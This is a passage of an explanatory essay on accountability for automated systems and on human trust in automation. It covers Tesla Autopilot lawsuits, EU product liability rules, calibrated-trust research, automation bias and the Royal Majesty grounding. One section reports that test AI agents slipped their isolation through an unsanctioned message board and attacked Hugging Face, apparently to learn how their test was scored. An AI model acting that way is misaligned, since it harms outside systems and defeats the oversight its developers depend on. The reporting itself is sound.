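The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it. Tesla called its failure to find the package a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. The judge partly granted the plaintiffs' request for sanctions. Whichever account is right, the company under investigation held the records, and outsiders got them only because the police had kept the car's computers and the plaintiffs could pay experts to read them. If an AI system runs entirely on its developer's servers, the police have no computers to keep from the scene of a failure.

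Public regulators have more power than private plaintiffs. Electrek reported in July 2026 that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had moved an inquiry covering 3.2 million Teslas to the last stage before it could force a recall. The agency is the sort of auditor Knowles and Richards have in mind, with both expertise and the authority to act. But few of the systems that lenders and employers use have a specialist regulator.

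Sanctions are often hidden too. In 2023 Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S hit a fire engine in California, about 12 minutes after he had engaged Autopilot. A lawsuit claimed that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led him to trust the system too much, and the judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". Tesla blamed Mendoza Martinez for ignoring its warnings. It settled on confidential terms before a jury could hear the case, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Tesla may have paid a great deal, but the public doesn't know how much, or whether a jury would have found the car defective.

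The Florida verdict may even encourage more secrecy. Tesla had turned down a chance to settle that case for $60 million (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025), so other companies now have a strong reason to accept such offers. Collective lawsuits could make more evidence public, but they are hard to sustain. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Tesla customers in California to sue as a class over its self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

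### When the machines surprise their makers

A case closer to what Matthias had in mind began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. If so, the score was the wrong kind of stake, because it gave the agents a reason to attack and no reason to be careful.

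California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, claiming that an attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This claim challenges the idea that nobody can foresee what such machines will do.

The claim is plausible even if nobody at OpenAI imagined a message board or an attack on Hugging Face. In ordinary negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not every detail of it. Someone who tests agents on breaking into computers can foresee that the agents might break into the wrong ones. The engineer of the Quebec Bridge was in a similar position.

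Whether developers are responsible for harm caused by their AI agents depends largely on how broadly a court describes that harm. Anyone can foresee that an agent might do something harmful, so a very broad description would make developers responsible for almost everything their agents do. A very narrow description would excuse them whenever an agent caused damage in a new way, which would reopen the responsibility gap. The California court has not yet chosen between the two.

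### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these problems. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, so courts will have to apply both for some years.

The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control, even if the product was safe when sold.

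Claimants will find it easier to get evidence. If someone makes a plausible case for compensation, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court will presume the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules might have shortened the search for the crash data in Florida.

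Compensation would also differ under the directive, because a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. If a European court found a car defective in a crash like McGee's, the manufacturer could have to pay the victims' whole compensation and then try to recover the driver's share from him. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so it has no equivalent of the $200 million.

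It also keeps a defence for companies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. For a learning machine, this raises the same difficulty as the California lawsuit, because the defence depends on what counts as the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered the particular mistake that the machine made, but the company probably could have discovered that the machine was prone to unpredictable mistakes and lacked adequate limits.

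The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not purely financial losses. It would probably not help the woman whose AI agent promised to submit her visa application and didn't. She would have to rely on the contract that the company wrote.

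## Calibrated trust: definition and measurement

Someone who supervises a machine has to decide, sometimes many times an hour, whether to let it carry on. Since the 1980s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have tried to measure the trust behind that decision. Their central idea is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do. Calibrated trust is easy to define but hard to measure, and one of the researchers who did most to spread the idea has since proposed a different goal.

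### Borrowing from trust between people

Sheridan's suggestion that trust affects how people use machines came from his interest in supervisory control, in which a person starts, watches and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically. The psychologist Bonnie Muir turned the suggestion into a model that experiments could test.

Muir adopted the sociologist Bernard Barber's idea that trust consists of expectations that the natural and social order will persist, that others are competent, and that they will put other people's interests before their own when duty requires it. She also drew on John Rempel and colleagues, who had studied close relationships and proposed that trust grows in stages. People first notice that a partner's acts are predictable, then conclude that the partner is dependable, and eventually have faith that goes beyond the evidence. Muir expected trust in a machine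 to develop in the same order.

### A simulated dairy

Muir and her supervisor, Neville Moray, tested the model on a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation to repeat their experiment. In her version, a pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator sets the heating by hand but can either control the pump herself or leave it to an automatic controller.

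The experimenter then varies how reliable the pump and its flow display are. The pump may deliver the amount the operator requests, deliver 10% too much every time, or vary at random around the requested rate. The display may be accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong. This gives nine combinations, and each operator completes four runs of each. After every run, she marks how much she trusts the pump on a 100-millimetre line.

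Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that operators used the automatic controller when they trusted it and otherwise worked by hand. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Lee and See recount that trust depended mainly on the machine's worst behaviour, and that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one. This makes sense because an operator can compensate for a constant error. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, an operator who wants 20 litres a second can ask for about 18.2.

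The stages came in a different order than expected. Faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that new operators had read what the controller was for but had hardly seen it work, so they had little besides its purpose on which to base their trust.

Jieun Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) found neither order in *Revisiting human-machine trust*. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. The researchers recruited twelve male students in Japan and analysed the results of nine, because the other three let the plant crash. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in a database of replications, records the study as a failure to replicate. Jieun Lee thinks people's familiarity with automation may have changed the result. The students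 left the pump on automatic for 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original experiment.

Nine students are too few to establish a new order, and their ratings of predictability and dependability were so similar that they were barely distinguishable statistically. The rebuilt plant may also have had different settings from the original. It is probably safest to conclude, as Lee and See already had in 2004, that trust in automation depends on the information people have and does not develop in fixed stages.

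The link between trust and use reappeared but was weak. Across 324 runs, the correlation between trust in the pump and time on automatic was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Six of the nine students never changed mode, whatever the pump was doing.

### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee, who later co-wrote the 2004 review, worked with Moray on a similar plant. In their 1992 experiment, trust fell gradually over several trials after a fault appeared, and took time to recover. It rose again after a passing fault. When a fault was permanent, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

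Lee and See write that a first-order differential equation can describe these changes. In its simplest form, it is

dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

T is the operator's present trust, and T* is the level it would eventually reach if the machine kept performing as it does now. The time constant, τ, determines how quickly T approaches T*. Suppose trust stands at 80 out of 100, a fault lowers T* to 40, and τ is two trials. Trust will be about 64 after one trial, 55 after two and 45 after four, falling fastest at first because the gap between T and T* is widest then.

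An operator whose trust has a long time constant will keep relying on a controller for some time after it breaks, then keep rejecting it after someone repairs it. If the time constant is very short, she might abandon a good controller after a single unlucky result.

In this simple form, the equation predicts that trust will recover completely, but in the 1992 experiment it did not. Lee and See suggest that operators who had taken over by hand could no longer see what the automatic controller would have done, so they had little chance to notice that it had improved. This problem should be smaller with automation that only gives information, because users can keep checking its suggestions without acting on them, for example when a system highlights possible targets on a screen.

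Trust holds up better when a system starts out reliable and gets worse than when it starts out unreliable and improves. Several researchers have looked for a level of reliability below which trust falls sharply, but their estimates range from 60% to 90%, so designers cannot assume any one figure will apply to a new system.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who distrusts the controller may still use it if she thinks she would do worse herself. In experiments published in 1994, John Lee and Moray therefore asked operators to rate their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. Operators tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and to take manual control when it didn't.

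For example, an operator who rates her trust at 70 and her self-confidence at 60 will probably use the controller. If a fault lowers her trust to 50, she will probably take over. A colleague whose trust also falls to 50, but whose self-confidence is 40, will probably leave it running. An experimenter who measured only trust could not explain why they behaved differently.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) explains most of the variation in operators' reliance with a model that combines trust with self-confidence and each operator's individual bias. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. Habit may account for part of the model's fit, since Lee and See note that reliance has inertia.

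This rule describes what people do, not necessarily what they should do. An operator who overrates the controller and herself by the same amount will still make the right choice, but one who judges the controller perfectly may choose wrongly if she misjudges herself, like the driver who took the outdated navigation system's detour.

### Lee and See's model

Lee and See brought these findings together in a model of appropriate trust. It has three main parts:

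- Calibration is poor if trust exceeds what the system can do (overtrust) or falls short of it (distrust).
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes different levels of capability. It is poor if a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a driver might trust her car to keep its lane but not to brake for pedestrians. With high temporal specificity, she would trust it less as soon as fog came down and more when it cleared.

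Operators can be quite specific about which parts of a system they trust. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

The model's three bases of trust are performance, process and purpose, and people infer one from another. A driver may conclude from years of good directions that her navigation system uses a sensible method, or expect good directions because she knows what the system is for. Trust is more fragile when it has only one basis. If she knows only the system's record, a run of bad directions leaves her with no other reason to trust it.

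Giving people accurate information is not enough to calibrate their trust, because they don't always weigh the evidence (the analytic process). They can also judge by category, rule or reputation (the analogical process), or respond with feeling (the affective process). Lee and See think feeling has the strongest influence, so people can be swayed by cues that have little to do with capability. They cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which websites seemed more credible if they responded quickly, gave a physical address and showed photographs of the organisation.

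The model also contains a feedback loop. Someone who trusts a system uses it, sees it work and may come to trust it more, while someone who trusts it slightly less may never use it and so never learn that it works. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead two similar people to opposite habits, and both may feel that experience has proved them right.

Lee and See warn against assuming that trust in machines works like trust in people. Automation lacks intentions. A colleague notices whether others trust him and may behave better to earn their trust, but the automation Lee and See studied did neither. Trust in machines may also develop in a different order, as in Muir and Moray's experiment. Giving a machine a human voice can hide these differences and create false expectations, and this problem is more serious with robots.

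They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. They suggest showing a system's past performance and how it depended on the situation, revealing intermediate results, and explaining what the system is for. They also consider that simpler, less capable automation might sometimes give better results than a more capable system that its users cannot understand.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

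Trust can be well calibrated overall but have poor resolution. Suppose a decision aid helps someone sort X-ray images, 80% of which are easy. The aid is right on 95% of the easy images but only 55% of the hard ones. The person working alone is right on 80% of both kinds.

| When she follows the aid | Easy images | Hard images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always | 95% | 55% | 87% |
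| Only on easy images | 95% | 80% | 92% |

The overall figures weight the easy images by 0.8 and the hard ones by 0.2. If she always follows the aid, she gets 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%. If she follows it only on easy images, she gets 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Suppose she believes that the aid is right 87% of the time. Her trust is then perfectly calibrated on average. But if she applies that figure to every image, she will always follow the aid, because 87% is better than her own 80%. She already knows the aid's average accuracy, so to gain the other five percentage points she needs to know which images the aid is more likely to get wrong.

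She also has to recognise those images. If she mistakes a fraction e of the easy images for hard ones, and the same fraction of the hard images for easy ones, her overall accuracy is (92 − 17e)%. With e at 0.1, she is right on 90.3% of images. Once e passes about 0.29, she would do better to follow the aid every time. A designer who wants people to use an aid selectively therefore has to check that they can tell easy cases from hard ones, especially if the images that are hard for the aid look easy to a person.

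### Three ways to measure trust

The most obvious way to measure trust is to ask people. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury developed one of the most widely used questionnaires in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (2000). They started from words that people associated with trust and distrust, and grouped those with similar meanings. Their scale has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Some concern distrust, such as whether the system is deceptive, and others concern the system's reliability, its integrity or the person's confidence in it.

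A questionnaire like this can reveal differences between groups of people or versions of a system, but it cannot show on its own whether anyone's trust is calibrated, because an average rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular level of performance. A single score for the whole system also doesn't measure resolution. The person with the X-ray images might give the same rating whether or not she knew that the aid did badly on hard ones.

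Researchers can instead observe how often people accept advice, how long they leave a controller running, or how closely they watch it. John Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. Behaviour is easier to compare with the right answer in each case, but it has many causes besides trust. Lee and See mention operators who knowingly let performance suffer to learn how a system behaves. An operator who lets a controller she doubts run a pump, just to see what happens, would appear to trust it.

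Physiological measures include skin conductance, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity. They do not interrupt the task, and they may detect reactions that people cannot report. In a gambling experiment described by Lee and See, healthy participants began to avoid risky choices, and showed a change in skin conductance before making one, while they still could not say which choices were risky. But skin conductance indicates arousal, which could come from distrust, a heavy workload or a sudden noise. To interpret it as distrust, a researcher needs other evidence, usually from asking people or watching what they do.

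These measures often disagree. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In research by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject help from the automated aids. Another experiment used a questionnaire about complacency, the tendency to trust automation too readily. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

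People's attitudes can differ from their behaviour, so disagreements like these do not necessarily mean that one of the measures is faulty. Researchers should probably ask people whether they feel comfortable with a system, but to find out whether people will catch its errors, they should test them on tasks where the system makes some.

Measuring calibration also requires measuring what the system can do. For *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (2023), Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that tried to calibrate trust, and excluded any that did not compare people's trust with the system's capabilities. An experiment might show that explanations increase trust, but unless it also measures how good the system is, it can't show whether trust became better calibrated.

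Only 96 papers qualified, and Wischnewski and colleagues concluded that weaknesses in measurement often made even these papers' results hard to interpret. The papers reported 61 laboratory studies and 40 online studies, but no field studies. Most of the evidence on how to calibrate trust therefore comes from people who used a system for the first time in an experiment and had little to lose if it failed.

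### Trust as exploration

Calibration suggests that there is a correct level of trust and that designers should bring people to it. In *Trust in Automation* (2013), Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and colleagues objected that trusting is a continuing process. At any moment a person may trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others, with or without good reason, and her judgments have to change as she learns more and as the system and the work change. Hoffman and his colleagues proposed that designers support active exploration, so that people can keep testing what a system can and cannot do.

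The person with the X-ray images could test the aid on ten hard images whose answers she already knows. If it were as accurate on these as on easy images, it would get at least nine right about 91% of the time, but if it were only 55% accurate, it would do so about 2% of the time. Ten images would usually be enough to reveal the weakness, and she could repeat the test after a software update.

Lee and See's model already accounts for part of this objection, since it treats trust as changeable and includes temporal specificity. Hoffman and colleagues add a more active role for the user, who looks for a system's limits instead of waiting for it to fail. But this exploration is only practical when tests are easy and safe. A driver should not test whether her car brakes for pedestrians by driving at one. Nor could she reasonably run enough trials to find a fault that occurs once in a million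 journeys, so she has to depend on other people's tests for such faults.

In 2023 John Lee himself, with Erin Chiou, moved away from calibration as the main goal. They argued that calibration research had neglected both the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation and the effects on the larger system, such as cooperation and the ability to recover from trouble. They proposed that designers support the process of trusting by making automation responsive, meaning it adapts to the person and the situation. Their framework covers the decision people face, the signals they and the automation exchange, the sequence of their interactions, and each side's strategies.

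Suppose an operator in the simulated dairy keeps overriding the pump controller because the vat is nearly empty. A designer who followed the calibration approach might show her the controller's record to help her judge more accurately when to use it. A responsive controller would detect the repeated overrides, ask whether she wanted to maintain the vat's level, and change the flow. This would keep the vat from running dry, which matters more than any rise in her trust.

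In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee connect this change of approach to AI. They point out that more capable and interactive systems no longer fit the older picture of a machine performing a well-defined task under human supervision. Lee and See's warning that the relationship is one-sided also applies less well to a machine that adjusts to its users.

Responsiveness solves a problem that calibration does not, because even a perfectly calibrated operator can be stuck with a controller that pursues the wrong goal. But it makes calibration harder to measure, since a controller that adapts to each operator has no single level of capability to compare with her trust. Responsiveness could also mislead the operator. A controller that always asked politely about her goals might win her trust while still burning the milk, and she would need to check its record to find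 out.

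## Overtrust and distrust of automated aids

Operators can rely on a machine too much or too little, and accidents and experiments provide many examples of both. Researchers disagree about how many of these errors to call bias, because some look like sensible responses to how the machine has behaved so far.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms that most researchers now use. Use is choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it distort their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without considering what job that leaves for the operator. It often leads to misuse, because the remaining job may be hours of watching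 a machine that rarely fails.

### Failing to notice failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor an automated system. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

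After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So those who missed failures could see them but had turned their attention to other tasks. That might be sensible with a routine that seldom fails, but it is harder to defend for the people whose routine was consistently poor.

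Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. They looked for omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which people follow the aid's advice when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students flew eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

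Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

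Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, but about six fewer right on the 12 where it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed in about a fifth of events, or at a lower failure rate if its failures came at the most dangerous moments.

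On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. In Lee and See's terms, they distrusted the aid, yet they still misused it. They did not seem to be saving their attention for something else, since their tracking was no better than the other group's and they reported making just as much effort. This is fairly good evidence of bias, at least among students for whom mistakes had no consequences.

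The experiment doesn't show whether participants had looked at the gauges before following a wrong instruction. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people do not consult easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A cruise ship's officers seem to have shown both.

### The Royal Majesty

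On 10 June 1995 the Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how a loose cable led to the accident.

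The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna came apart about 52 minutes after she left port. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimated positions while the wind and sea pushed the ship west.

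An alarm for bad GPS data compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's estimate. Earlier GPS problems had usually set it off. This time both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, could have revealed the error, but the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately checking one system against the other.

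On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He didn't check by eye which buoy it was, and it was probably a different one, far to the west. On the next watch, lookouts reported red lights that should not have been there, and the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. When a lookout later reported blue and white water dead ahead, he again did nothing. The chief officer's mistake looks like weak automation bias, and the second officer's is closer to the strong kind.

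Sources differ on how long the ship was off course. Lee and See write that it drifted for 24 hours, while the NTSB says the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours. According to the times in the NTSB's account, the ship departed a little over 34 hours before the grounding and first lost satellite data about 33½ hours before it.

The officers had some reason to trust the GPS. It had worked well for years, and when it had failed, they had usually found out. But they could learn only from the failures they noticed, and only from a limited number of trips. At one cruise a week, the ship had made about 156 trips in its three years of service. A silent fault that occurred on one trip in 100 would have had about a one in five chance of never appearing in that time.

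The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the system, their inadequate training and the system's design as probable causes. The officers had learned to use the system on the job, without a formal course, and whoever installed it had not used the receiver's connection for a louder alarm. Parasuraman and Riley would call such decisions abuse.

### Alarms that are usually false

The alarm on the Royal Majesty was silent when it should have sounded. False alarms, by contrast, lead people to distrust a system, and Parasuraman and Riley consider them a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is.

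Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 1,000 checks. The alarm detects 99% of hazards and sounds falsely on 1% of the checks where there is none. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is true is

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

In 100,000 checks there will be 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are true. An operator is right to say that the alarm is nearly always wrong when it sounds, even though its designer is right to say that it is 99% accurate.

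Whether she should ignore the alarm depends on what is at stake. If responding costs c and responding to a true alarm prevents a loss of L, she should respond when 0.09 × L is greater than c, that is, when L is more than about 11 times c. She could reasonably ignore an alarm like this if it warned of a paper jam, but a pilot could not if it warned of a mountain. Even an alarm she ignores still raises the estimated chance of a hazard from 0.1% to 9%.

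Many people do something in between. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to roughly the proportion of alarms that they expected to be true. An operator who did this at random with the alarm above would respond to 9% of alarms and so catch only about 9 of the 99 hazards it detected. If the alarms all look alike and the stakes are the same each time, she should respond to all of them or none, unless she has another way to tell true alarms from false ones, such as checking a second instrument.

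For half of the alarms to be true, the designer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% without missing more hazards. This is difficult because a less sensitive alarm usually misses more of them. The designer could instead have the alarm wait until the danger is nearly certain, but by then a person may have no time to react, so the machine would have to act itself.

The US Air Force took this approach with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, perhaps after losing consciousness in a tight turn, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. Its designers made it wait until the last moment so that it would not interfere with pilots flying low on purpose.

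Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), one of the few studies of trust in automation among people whose lives depend on it. In the first year's results, pilots generally trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical of it. Reports that it had saved other pilots increased their trust. Its failures did not seem to harm its reputation, partly because pilots blamed them on faulty hardware. But most pilots will rarely or never need the system to save them, so what they say in interviews does not show whether they would notice if it stopped working.

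### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People can be much less forgiving of a machine's errors than these pilots were. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students had done, based on their applications. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants first saw the model's results on practice cases, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's.

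Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Choosing a forecaster who has just done worse is an error, and in these experiments it cost people money. It can still be reasonable to think less of a model after seeing it make mistakes, especially if one had expected it to be nearly perfect.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from other people. Participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured reliance by how far the answer moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 60 kilograms, is advised 80 and settles on 68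 has moved 40% of the way.

The two results are compatible because the experiments put people in different situations. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, summarise the first as a reaction to seeing an algorithm err and the second as a preference for algorithms in structured tasks. Logg and her colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference for algorithms also weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This fits the finding from the simulated dairy that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves.

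Disuse can also occur among people who prefer algorithms. Someone who moves 40% of the way towards an algorithm's advice and 25% of the way towards a person's prefers the algorithm. But if the algorithm is much more accurate than she is, she should move more than 40% of the way.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Designers could use this to overcome aversion to a model, provided that people's adjustments do not cancel out the model's advantage.

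### Cognitive surrender

A chatbot usually explains its answers, so it can persuade people in a way that a gauge cannot. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with "cognitive offloading", in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

Researchers tested people on seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

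People with access to a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They got 71.0% of puzzles right when the chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

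In another experiment with 450 people, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without these incentives. Even so, when the chatbot was wrong, they got only 45.5% of puzzles right, compared with 64.2% for people who had the same incentives but no chatbot.

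These results show convincingly that a confident wrong answer can mislead people who might otherwise have been right, but they are weaker evidence that people stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer, which gives a rate of 73.2% across their experiments. But the wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who appeared to surrender would have made the same mistake anyway, and others may have checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

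Access to the chatbot also helped on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. In the first experiment, the average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way, access would help as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. People who are better at a task need a more accurate assistant before they should rely on it. People working alone did better with incentives, and the chatbot would then have had to be right more than about 53% of the time to help.

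People with the chatbot were also 11.7 percentage points more confident. Their accuracy rose by only about five points, so roughly half of the extra confidence was unjustified.

### Bias or a sensible response?

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is statistically better may be the best choice. Participants who had used ChatGPT before probably expected it to solve short puzzles correctly, and in the first experiment nobody told them when it was wrong. It was therefore reasonable for them to follow it, even though the experimenters had arranged for it to give some wrong answers. Participants who received feedback had less excuse, but they saw only a few puzzles and could not reliably tell a wrong answer from a right one without solving the puzzle themselves.

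Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests a single cause for errors that may have several. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often she should have looked and find that she looked less often.

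Such a calculation needs the chance p that a check will prevent a loss, the size L of the loss and the cost c of checking. Checking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c. Suppose comparing the Royal Majesty's GPS with Loran-C had cost $10 of an officer's time at each of 34 hourly fixes, or $340 for the voyage. With a loss of $7 million, the checks would have been worthwhile if they prevented a grounding more than once in about 20,000 voyages, so by this standard the officers checked far too little.

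An officer might never discover this from his own experience. If he had compared the two systems every hour for three years, he would probably have found nothing serious, and each uneventful check would have made the next seem less necessary. A shipping company has more reason to insist on the checks, because it can learn from accidents on other ships and bears the cost of accidents on its own. Misuse of this kind is partly the organisation's failure, even when each officer responds sensibly to what he has seen.

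The errors an aid causes also have to be weighed against those it prevents. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. With help from AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias, which would be a little under 2% of all readings. Removing the AI would have prevented those errors, but the clinicians would have made far more of their own. The researchers instead studied how the AI went wrong and adjusted it to give it fewer chances to mislead people.

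The remedy depends on why people err. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes people who do not realise that they can choose between the machine and another method from people who misjudge which would work better. A reminder to use Loran-C might help an officer who has forgotten about it, but not one who is convinced that GPS is always superior. That officer would need to see cases in which GPS had failed without warning. Just telling people that they are responsible may do little. In research on AI-assisted hiring that BrainFacts also describes, emphasising to people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but giving them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did.

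## Trust in robots that behave like people

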